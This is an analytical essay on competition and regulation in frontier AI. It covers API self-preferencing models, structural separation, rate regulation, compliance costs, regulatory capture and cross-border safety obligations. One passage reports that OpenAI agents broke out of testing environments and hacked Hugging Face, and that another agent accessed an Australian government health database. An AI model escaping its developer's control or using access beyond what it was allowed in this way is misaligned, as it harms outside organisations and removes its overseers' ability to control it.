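Outright refusals, like the one Windsurf faced, are easy to notice. A developer could also disadvantage its rivals less visibly, by giving them slower answers or a shorter context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) uses a formal model to work out when this would be profitable.

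The model has one provider, which sells API access and also has its own application, a number of identical rivals that build applications on the same API, and consumers who choose among all the applications. The provider moves first. It sets the API price and the quality of service for itself and for its rivals, and the rivals decide whether to enter the market. Each company then chooses its price and how much effort to put into its application. An application's quality is

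Q = αq + (1 − α)e,

where q is the quality of the AI service, e is the company's own effort, and α is the importance of the AI service. For a coding tool, Besanson puts α at 0.7 to 0.8.

Degrading a rival's service wins customers for the provider's own application, but it also drives away rivals who pay for the API. The provider gives itself better service than its rivals when

α · m · s₀ · (1 − s₀ + s) > p · ρ · η / q.

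The left side is the benefit of a wider quality gap, where m is the profit margin on the provider's application, s₀ is that application's market share and s is each rival's share. The right side is the API revenue at stake, where p is the API price, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, η is the percentage by which entry rises when service quality rises by 1 percent, and q is now the quality that rivals receive.

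Suppose the provider has half the market, five rivals have 8 percent each, α is 0.8 and m is 2. With Besanson's baseline values otherwise (p = 0.15, ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.5, with the cost of quality set at 1), the provider chooses a quality of 0.40 for itself and about 0.16 for its rivals. If the API price doubles, the rivals become more valuable as customers, and the quality they receive rises to about 0.24. A price cap would have the reverse effect, so a regulator who forces the API price down without also policing quality gives the provider a reason to make the service it sells them worse.

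Besanson extends the model in three ways. A provider may treat rivals well until they have built their products around its API and switching is expensive, then degrade the service. An assistant that chooses among tools for its user may favour the provider's own. A provider may also keep its best model for selected partners, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which went to about 12 organisations. Besanson thinks this advantage lasts longer than the other two, because competition over the ordinary model does not erode it.

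The trade-off is plausible, but the paper's estimates for real companies are not. Besanson puts the quality gap at 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business, and writes that readers can reconstruct such figures from the listed inputs, but they can't. When the cost of quality is 1, the provider's own quality equals α · m · s₀(1 − s₀). For Google, the paper sets α at 0.80 and the margin m at 0.40, and s₀(1 − s₀) is never more than 0.25, so Google's own quality is at most 0.08. A gap of 0.27 is therefore impossible, and since the same inputs give rivals a quality of about 0.19, Google would have no reason to degrade their service at all. The problem seems to be the margin, because the model's pricing rule implies a value of 1/(1 − s₀), which is at least 1, rather than 0.40.

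Two of the model's assumptions also matter a lot. The first is that rivals pay a flat fee, so the provider loses nothing when a degraded rival stays in the market but serves fewer people. Real developers mostly charge by the token and would lose revenue, which gives them less reason to degrade the service. The second is that there is only one provider. Besanson acknowledges that software for switching between AI models weakens the incentive to degrade further. Without a competing provider, the model also can't represent Kaplan's reason for cutting off Windsurf, which was that OpenAI was about to own it.

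Besanson's remedy has four parts:

- **Equal service.** A provider may not give its own applications materially better service than it gives similar outside customers. Auditors would test this by sending identical requests through both channels.
- **Routing records.** An assistant that chooses among tools must keep a record of the options, the choice and any commercial ties behind it.
- **Fair terms.** Prices and conditions may not single out rivals, or punish customers who also use another provider.
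- **Open rules for restricted models.** A provider that reserves a model for selected partners must publish its reasons beforehand, admit everybody with a comparable legitimate need, and publish the conditions for a wider release.

The rules for restricted models are the most useful part for frontier AI because they help distinguish safety precautions from attempts to shut out competitors. Besanson judges that Anthropic met these rules with Mythos Preview because it published its purpose, included its competitors Google and Microsoft among the partners, and committed to a broader release once safeguards were ready.

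These duties would apply only to providers that meet four conditions: customers depend on the service, the provider competes with them, switching is costly, and the provider has been shown to discriminate, for example by a measured quality gap above 0.1. Besanson lists Google and OpenAI as meeting all four, but also states that nobody has systematically measured the gap. Both companies score far below the threshold in the alternative test for restricted models. Under the paper's own rule, neither company qualifies until an audit measures the gap.

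### Separation of businesses

A company that has no applications has little reason to degrade those of other companies. The Hepburn Act of 1906 applied this idea to American railways. With one exception, it banned them from carrying goods from companies in which they had a stake. A railway that owned a coal mine could no longer put its own coal ahead of a competitor's.

Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it. They prefer this to a duty of equal treatment mainly because it is easier to enforce. A regulator can easily establish that a cloud company owns an AI developer, but proving that the company served another developer's model a little more slowly takes continuous monitoring, or complaints from customers who may be afraid to report their supplier. They would keep a duty to serve, because a separate cloud company can also favour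 some customers over others. For now, they would let companies combine chips with cloud computing, since the benefits of doing so are unsettled.

Ramzanali turns the idea into a draft bill. A company that rents out computing infrastructure could not also own AI models, AI applications or other software that depends on it, and the separated companies could not share staff or directors. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might profit, because investors often value a conglomerate at less than its businesses would be worth separately.

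The bill exempts private clouds, which are data centres that a company uses only for itself, so Meta could keep both its data centres and its models. The exemption makes the law simpler to administer, but it rewards companies for renting out less computing capacity. Google could comply by selling its cloud business and building new data centres for Gemini alone, which a developer like Anthropic could not use.

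Separation would also leave cloud providers with the power to withhold compute. An independent Amazon Web Services would have less reason to favour one developer over another, but it could still suspend any of them, and a government could still order it to. The effect on who can build models is less certain. Independent developers would get a more neutral supplier, but three of the richest potential competitors would lose the advantage of training on a cloud they own. Besanson treats separation as a last resort because it gives up the savings from running both businesses together.

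### Price regulation

A duty to serve everybody is worth little if the owner can charge a prohibitive price, so lawmakers have often combined it with limits on rates. The traditional formula for a utility's permitted revenue is

R = O + D + rB,

where O is operating cost, D is the year's depreciation, B is the value of the capital invested and r is the permitted rate of return.

This works tolerably for a power station, which lasts for decades, but badly for a frontier model, because few people can predict how long a model will stay competitive. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion a year to run, and the permitted return is 10 percent, a regulator that expects the model to last one year would permit revenue of 5 + 1 + 0.1 = $6.1 billion for that year. A regulator that expects it to last two years would permit 5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = $5.6 billion for the first year, and if the model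 is obsolete after twelve months, the developer never recovers the other half of its training cost. The formula also reimburses a developer for whatever it spends, which weakens the incentive to find cheaper methods.

Besanson advises against cost-based prices because they would reduce innovation, and Goldstein and Salib oppose them for similar reasons. Narechania and Sitaraman include rate regulation among the available tools, but they also suggest a *public option*, a government-owned cloud that competes with private ones. Private companies would then have to match its price and quality, and nobody would need to calculate their costs. Japan has started building a public supercomputer for AI companies. The American plan for a National AI Research Resource is more ambiguous because the government might rent capacity from the existing cloud companies.

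Of these tools, only a public cloud adds computing capacity. It also gives the state a new power, because officials must decide which developers can use the machines.

### Supervision of firms whose failure would spread

Bank supervisors monitor a bank's safety because its failure can bring down other banks. The same reasoning applies to a technology company that many banks use. The US Treasury warned in 2023 that an incident at one cloud provider could affect many financial firms at once. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, listed dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI in finance.

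Several countries already supervise suppliers to financial firms. In the United States, a 1962 law lets federal regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. In Britain, a 2023 act lets the Treasury designate a supplier as critical, and the financial regulators can then set rules for it directly.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers to financial firms. The first list of these suppliers, published that November, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Supervisors can demand information from the listed companies, inspect them and recommend changes. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. That order binds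 the customer rather than the supplier, and the act doesn't cover suppliers with no financial clients.

The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* goes further, proposing a dedicated regulator that would audit and stress-test cloud companies regardless of who their customers are. Ramzanali would designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure in its own right. In the United States, that designation mostly means sharing information about threats, but it would also let the government use the Defense Production Act to allocate cloud capacity for defence, so officials could decide who gets compute first in an emergency.

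This kind of supervision aims to keep services running, so it can conflict with safety rules that aim to stop them. A bank that relied on Anthropic's two withdrawn models would have experienced the June 2026 order as the kind of sudden failure its supervisor worries about. If banks come to depend on frontier models, officials who can order a shutdown will need to agree with bank supervisors on advance notice, or at least on a substitute model.

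### Cohen's objection

All these tools leave the infrastructure itself largely unchanged. Cohen argues in *Public Utility for What?* that this is their weakness, because utility law is good at securing access to a system and its outputs but much less good at governing how the system is built and what goes into it. Her evidence is the history of energy and water regulation, where the traditional rules have worked poorly on newer problems of this kind. For instance, an electricity customer's right to a connection does not determine whether the power comes from coal or wind.

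Cohen is more concerned about data than about any other input to AI. She argues that the huge datasets behind AI models are becoming infrastructure, and a more flexible kind than roads or cables. The owner of mapping data, for example, can redirect traffic across a whole city, not just control it on one road. Much of the training data comes from an internet that large platforms have shaped to track people and hold their attention, which encourages certain kinds of content and communication. Cohen partly attributes AI models' invented facts and antisocial answers to this source. If she is right, a neutrality rule would give every startup equal access to a model without correcting these faults.

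The flattering version of GPT-4o supports her argument, since equal access to it would have spread the flattery more evenly without reducing it. But developers also shape a model's behaviour after training it on internet text, so better data would probably not fully remove either fault.

Narechania and Sitaraman's earlier work provides a basis for a reply. They think rules about market structure complement rules about harmful outputs, and that mapping the supply chain helps regulators decide where to intervene. If the problem is the quality of training data, for example, a regulator could set rules for the companies that store and process it. They also expect competition to improve quality, since a dominant supplier of cancer-diagnosis software has little reason to make it more accurate. But they add that neither competition nor regulation is certain to fix problems such as bias.

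The competition argument is the weaker half of this reply, because rival developers train on much the same internet. The argument for rules about inputs is stronger and has a precedent. In 1893 Congress required American railways to fit their trains with power brakes and automatic couplers, a rule that governed equipment rather than access or prices. A licence for frontier developers could carry similar conditions, such as disclosing the sources of their training data. Cohen's objection therefore counts most against proposals that rely on access alone. Meeting it would mean giving a public authority some say over how developers build their models, which access rules leave to the developers.

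## Whether the cost of compliance favours large firms

Rules about how developers build their models cost money to follow. Critics of AI regulation often argue that large firms can absorb this cost and small ones can't, so a law meant to restrain OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could end up protecting them. The argument has four premises:

1. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, meaning that it does not grow with a firm's sales.
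2. A fixed cost weighs more heavily on smaller firms.
3. Exemptions for small firms do not remove this disadvantage.
4. Large firms shape the rules to suit themselves.

Fixed compliance costs would weigh more heavily on small firms even without any lobbying. The claim about influence is that large firms may also want those costs.

### A fixed cost, measured two ways

Suppose a safety law costs every frontier developer $20 million a year in testing, documentation and staff. The figure is invented.

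| Developer's annual revenue | $20 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% |
| $1 billion | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% |

The smallest developer gives up a fifth of its revenue, which may be more than its whole profit margin, while the largest barely notices.

The cost looks much smaller to somebody deciding whether to enter the market. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a trend that would put the cost of a single frontier training run above $1 billion by 2027. Compliance at $20 million would add 2 percent to a $1 billion entry cost, and an investor willing to risk $1 billion will rarely refuse to risk $1.02 billion. If all developers together earn $4.5 billion above their running costs, the market has room for four developers with or without the law, because that sum covers the entry cost 4.5 times without it and 4.4 times with it.

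These comparisons lead to different conclusions because they concern different firms. The share of revenue shows how the law affects a company that already has sales, while the share of training cost shows whether the law keeps out a company that could otherwise have entered. A company with $100 million in revenue can't pay for a $1 billion training run out of its sales, so unless investors fund it, the training cost would exclude it from the frontier even without the law.

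But the law could matter a lot to developers slightly behind the leaders. At the growth rates given earlier, a developer one year behind the leader pays about a ninth as much for training, or $111 million, and a compliance cost of $20 million would add 18 percent to that. Goldstein and Salib's case against natural monopoly depends on these followers. A rule that covered them could therefore weaken competition without affecting the race among the leaders.

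### What frontier safety rules cost

Published estimates are far below $20 million. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from a non-profit that was calling for stricter rules, priced the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, the most demanding version then under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months of internal testing, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 of documentation and quality management. Adding up these items gives the following totals:

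| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Investment rises 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the cost of compliance rises only 1.7-fold. This fits the premise that compliance is mostly a fixed cost, but the result partly follows from the analysis's assumption that internal testing takes only a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute.

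The percentages are probably too low, because The Future Society counts the full price of the chips, although a developer can rent them or reuse them for its next model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model with 10²⁵ operations at only tens of millions of euros. If training cost €40 million, compliance would add about 2.5 percent.

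American estimates mostly measure the work of compliance in hours. The Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that developers of the most powerful models report quarterly on their training plans, security and safety tests. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to file seven reports with nothing new in them before it could stop. According to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, the department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, all with ample resources.

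The department estimated that compliance would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three industry groups called this a significant underestimate. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

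*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used a similar method to estimate the time needed to comply with New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. The chatbots' answers suggested 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At $100.61 an hour, the rate a California study assumed for lawyers, the higher figure comes to about $283,000.

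Nobody measured any of these costs, and official estimates of paperwork burdens have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors, who found one estimate as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

The estimates also leave out some potentially large costs, such as protecting a model from theft or delaying its release while tests continue. Unlike a fixed cost, the cost of delay rises with the revenue a model would earn. A one-month delay costs a developer about $83 million if the model would have earned $1 billion a year, and about $8 million if it would have earned $100 million.

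Compliance can be a much larger share of costs for companies that build specialised products. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that compliance would cost about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards for a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and models. A cost of €400,000 would be less than 1 percent of the investment in the smallest model in The Future Society's analysis, but 17 percent of a €2.4 million project.

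### Evidence from other industries

Laws on frontier AI are too recent to show much about their effect on competition, so the best evidence comes from older rules.

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured the share of American firms' wage bills spent on compliance. They scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the scores with government data on staff and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. On their strictest definition, the average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance.

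Trebbi and colleagues found that mid-sized firms bore the heaviest compliance burden. The share that firms with around 500 employees spent on compliance was about 47 percent higher than the smallest firms' share and 18 percent higher than the largest firms' share. Exemptions help explain why small firms had lower costs. Large firms save money by giving the work to specialists. They found no sign that differences in enforcement mattered.

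So fixed costs give the largest firms an advantage over medium-sized ones, but the smallest do better than both. The study covers existing firms and does not separate the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which matters most to new firms. The general pattern probably applies to AI better than the percentages do, because staff numbers are a poor measure of size for a developer that might employ a few hundred people and spend billions on chips.

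Two studies of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, look more directly at competition. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing as a user in France. They recorded which outside vendors each site used for services such as advertising and counting visitors.

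One week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent, and concentration among the vendors had risen by 17 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. Across all vendors, both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. In advertising, which regulators watched most closely, concentration rose by 25.3 percent at first and was still 6.3 percent higher at the end of the year.

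The rebound is hard to interpret. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show what would have happened without the law. They are more confident about the sudden change in the first week.

Besides higher compliance costs for small vendors, this concentration may also reflect how websites chose which vendors to drop. They may have kept the large ones because they expected a better product or less legal risk. A hospital that could be fined for the AI it uses might choose Google over a startup to reduce its own legal risk, even if the law cost neither supplier anything. Such choices could concentrate the market for AI services, although they wouldn't change how many companies can afford to train a frontier model.

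*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It found that about a third of available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new entry fell by 47.2 percent. In the paper's theory, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds its development cost. The GDPR raised that cost and reduced advertising revenue, so fewer apps were worth launching.

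There were fewer popular new apps, too. The number that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

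Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control condition and lacked a key variable, so it probably overestimated how many apps left because of the GDPR. The survey is some evidence that the law drove out at least some of them, but it can't confirm the figure of a third.

These results have little bearing on companies that spend $1 billion on training, because an app can be so cheap to make that the cost of a few days of legal advice determines whether it is worth launching. The study is more relevant to small companies that build applications on frontier models or adapt open-weight ones, if safety rules cover those companies at all.

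### Exemptions and entity-based regulation

Frontier AI laws can exempt small developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a compute threshold, and both define a "large" frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York originally defined large developers by compute, but switched to revenue in an amendment that also brought its law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

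Ball and Ramakrishnan propose **entity-based regulation** as an alternative to compute thresholds, with legal duties triggered by a characteristic of the company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

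They compare this with finance. American law regulates many banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines one by one because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes more dangerous after leaving the factory. They argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers in this respect.

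Entity-based rules can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a spy on the staff, the theft of a secret training method, or a developer's internal use of an unreleased system. They avoid arguments about what counts as a new model, too, because a covered company could report regularly on dangerous capabilities in any of its systems, whether it trained them from scratch or modified them.

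The choice of trigger affects who has to comply. The table applies three tests separately to invented companies:

| Company | Compute above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | AI research above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer with $50 billion in revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New laboratory with no sales, spending $2 billion on a very large model | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
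| Follower with $300 million in revenue, spending $400 million on smaller models | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Retailer with $10 billion in revenue, spending $100 million on a small model | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |

A law that covers only developers with both high compute and high revenue would exempt the new laboratory from the duties of a large developer, even though it might be building one of the most capable models in the world. The $20 million cost of compliance is a weak reason for that exemption, since it is only 1 percent of what the laboratory spends. A spending test would cover the laboratory and still exempt the follower, for which compliance would be a heavier burden.

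Exempting the follower reduces safety. Moonshot had about the same revenue as the follower shortly before it released Kimi K3, which came close to the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach would be inadequate if models well behind the frontier became dangerous, and they have no good way to regulate such models.

Thresholds can also discourage growth. Suppose a company keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit, and compliance costs $20 million a year once revenue passes $500 million. Crossing the threshold cuts the company's annual profit from $50 million to $30 million, and profit doesn't recover until revenue reaches $700 million. If compliance cost $1 million, profit would recover once revenue reached $510 million. Trebbi and colleagues cite research showing that unusually many firms stay below their efficient size in Europe, where lighter rules for small businesses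 are common.

A fast-growing AI company is unlikely to limit its sales to avoid $1 million in compliance costs. If the costs were higher, it might sell itself to a larger developer, whose existing compliance department could take on its models for less. It might also split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one business in areas such as banking and labour law, and that such splits would be easy to spot in an industry with so few firms.

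Lawmakers can reduce the jump in compliance costs at a size threshold by phasing in duties as companies grow. The European Commission describes changes to the AI Act that extend some of the relief for small and medium-sized companies, such as simpler technical documentation, to slightly larger ones.

Thresholds fixed in dollars need updating. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. If a developer's research spending grew at that rate from $200 million, it would pass $1 billion in less than two years, so a threshold meant for today's leaders would soon cover their smaller rivals. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect an entity-based threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, but it would still need some.

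Even if an exemption is well designed, customers can still ask a small developer for the documents its larger rivals publish. The claim that exemptions leave small firms at a disadvantage is therefore partly true, though the remaining cost depends on what customers want as well as on the law.

### How developers influence the rules

Regulatory capture happens when the firms a regulator oversees steer the regulator or its rules. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes how lawmakers, who know little about AI, could turn to the leading developers for advice and end up with safety rules that also keep out competitors.

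Sam Altman's 2023 request for a federal licensing agency fits this account, but large companies have also opposed regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, said that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI "imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", as IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) reports. The association, along with other groups, also objected to the Commerce Department's estimate of reporting hours.

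OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. According to AllMind's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act*, the fund planned to spend millions against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the act.

Self-interest could explain why an executive would ask for a licensing agency and oppose state bills. A general licensing requirement burdens newcomers as well as incumbents, while a law like the RAISE Act puts most of its burden on incumbents. But an executive who sincerely wanted one strong federal law could take the same positions. A company's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule will protect it. The rule's text is better evidence, because it shows who has to comply and whether the duties grow with the size of the company.

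Capture can also weaken rules. The law firm ZwillGen lists requirements in California's vetoed bill SB 1047 that its successor, SB 53, left out, including annual outside audits, the ability to shut down a covered model completely, and penalties based on computing costs. These omissions made the law cheaper to follow, which helps small developers, but they also left developers with more control over their own models. It is unclear how much of this was due to lobbying, since SB 53 drew on an expert report that the governor commissioned after his veto.

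A developer can weaken enforcement without lobbying at all if it controls the evidence. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, analyse this with a formal model of one developer and one business customer. The developer chooses how open to inspection it will be, *t*, and how much effort to put into reducing harm, *e*. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, *m*. The probability of harm is θ − *e*, where θ is the risk without any safety effort, and the probability that usable evidence of harm emerges is

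p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm),

where α and β measure how much openness and monitoring help.

The developer offers only the minimum openness that customers insist on, because anything more costs money and makes penalties more likely. Customers who can't easily switch suppliers gain little from finding a problem, so they monitor less. The developer then faces less risk of a penalty and puts less effort into safety. Burnat and Davidson call the result *proxy compliance*, in which the developer meets the visible requirement but does too little to prevent harm.

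In their example, θ is 0.6 and the minimum openness is 0.2:

| Conditions | Safety effort | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audit | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Switching is easier, no independent audit | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audit | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Independent audits are the most powerful remedy in the model because they produce evidence that the developer can't withhold. But required openness also works better than the paper's emphasis suggests. If the minimum openness is doubled to 0.4 and switching stays hard, solving the same equations gives a safety effort of 0.35 and a probability of harm of 0.25, which is slightly better than the result of making switching easier. This only applies to documents that make a system easier to inspect.

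The numbers are illustrative, and the model has only one developer, so it can't show whether the cost of openness drives others out of the market. It also takes the regulator's powers as given, so it doesn't cover lobbying. But it shows how a documentation rule could leave small developers with a fixed cost while doing little to improve safety.

Independent audits don't seem especially expensive. The Future Society estimated that outside evaluations would cost about €101,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €410,000 for one trained with 10²⁶. In both cases, that is less than half its estimate for all other compliance work. Burnat and Davidson cite research showing that auditors need access to a model's weights, training data and test records, so a thorough audit could cost more. They also warn that auditors can share a developer's interest in merely looking rigorous, in which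 case every developer would be paying for more paperwork.

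## Obligations that several countries accept

A developer that sells in ten countries may have to pay for nearly the same safety tests and documents ten times. Suppose a full set costs €1 million. If every country demands its own set, the developer pays €10 million. If the other nine accept the first country's set for a filing fee of €100,000 each, it pays €1.9 million. The €8.1 million saved is 2.7 percent of revenue for a company with €300 million in sales and 0.016 percent for one with €50 billion. On these invented figures, interoperable obligations would help smaller developers most, which is the main reason to expect them to spread control among more developers.

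### What has to match

One act of compliance can count in several countries only if those countries have a common scope, common evidence, recognition and shared follow-up. Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and sends the results to regulators in France, Canada and Japan. Common scope means all three countries' laws cover the model. Common evidence means all three regulators accept the same kind of test. Recognition means the Canadian and Japanese regulators rely on the French regulator's conclusions instead of repeating the work.

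The three countries also need to share follow-up after the release. If Paris later discovers that the test was faulty, it has to tell the others, and the three need to have agreed who investigates. Frontier models already cause incidents that cross borders. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent run by OpenAI, which is based in California, had accessed an Australian government database of health statistics.

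Governments can make obligations interoperable in four main ways, which differ in how much authority each state gives up:

| Method | How it works | Authority a state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | Several states pass the same text | Changing the text alone |
| Mutual recognition | Authorities accept each other's approvals or findings | Re-examining what a partner has approved |
| Equivalence decision | One state declares another's rules as good as its own | Very little, because it can withdraw the decision |
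| Shared technical standards | Laws refer to a common standard for tests or documents | Drafting the technical detail |

Even when countries have identical rules, a developer may still have to file the same report with every authority. Mutual recognition removes this repetition. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration can rely on a European inspector's report on a medicine factory in Italy.

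In a broader kind of mutual recognition, countries accept each other's rules. In 1979 the European Court of Justice held that West Germany could not block imports of a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing less alcohol than German law required. Germany could still set rules for German producers, but it lost much of its control over what German shops could sell.

Equivalence decisions are one-sided, so they favour whoever has the larger market. The European Union recognised Switzerland's stock exchanges as equivalent, then let the recognition lapse in 2019 during a dispute over a broader treaty. Shared standards give some power to private bodies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a developer complies if it follows an official European standard, and companies supply many of the experts who write such standards.

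### One developer under three sets of rules

A hypothetical developer has $800 million in annual revenue and customers in Europe, California and New York. Its current model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and its successor will take 1.2 × 10²⁶.

The current model is three times over the EU's threshold, so the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a safety framework explaining how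 it will assess and limit dangers, and a report on each model by the time of release.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though federal law could displace both. The current model is below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in both laws, so neither requires anything for it. Its successor is above every threshold. In California, the duties begin when the developer starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. Because the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million, it also has the duties of a large developer in both states.

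| Duty for the successor | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Send to the AI Office | Publish | Publish |
| Report on the model | Send to the AI Office by release | Publish by release | Publish by release |
| Outside evaluators | Use in most cases | Disclose their role | Disclose their role |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
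| Authority | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

A developer could use the same framework, model report and evaluators' findings for the EU and both states, provided it writes the European versions first. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, where a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyber attack by a model acting largely on its own, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The EU code covers similar dangers, adds harmful manipulation and asks for more detail, so a document written only for California would probably not satisfy it. The developer could send Brussels the full text and publish an edited version for the two states, which allow it to remove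 trade secrets and sensitive security information.

Other filings each serve only one authority. The EU requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. California requires regular summaries of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models, and New York requires a statement of who owns the company.

Incident reports are harder to combine because the deadlines differ. If the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, the developer has two days to report it under the code, three in New York and usually fifteen in California. If the model causes a death, New York's deadline comes first, because the code allows ten days. The developer could send all three authorities a short notice within two days and add details later, which the code already provides for.

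But the authorities also define an incident differently. If the successor's agents hacked another company during a test, as OpenAI's did, the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches could apply. In California, a hack that injured nobody would count as an incident only in narrower circumstances, such as when the model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

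It is even unclear which compute counts toward the threshold. The Commission's guidelines include the compute a developer spends on generating artificial training data. California's SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention artificial data. If a quarter of the successor's compute went into producing such data, the remaining 9 × 10²⁵ operations might be too few for SB 53 to apply.

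Reusing documents would save this developer a lot of drafting, but the three authorities would still judge it separately, and none has to accept another's conclusions. SB 53 does let California's Office of Emergency Services treat a federal standard for incident reports as equivalent if it is at least as strict, but the law has no such provision for foreign regulators.

### What the international agreements require

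The oldest of the current international schemes began in 2023, when the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code with eleven recommended actions for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework for the code since February 2025. Developers answer a common questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Participation is voluntary, the OECD does not verify the answers, and regulators do not have to accept them as proof of compliance.

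Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU, launched a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, works on common evidence. Its members have tested models together, and these exercises suggest that small differences in how institutes set up a test can change the results. This work is useful preparation for mutual recognition, since Japan's institute has little reason to trust a British score that it can't reproduce. But the network cannot order a developer to submit a model, and its members don't promise to act on each other's findings.

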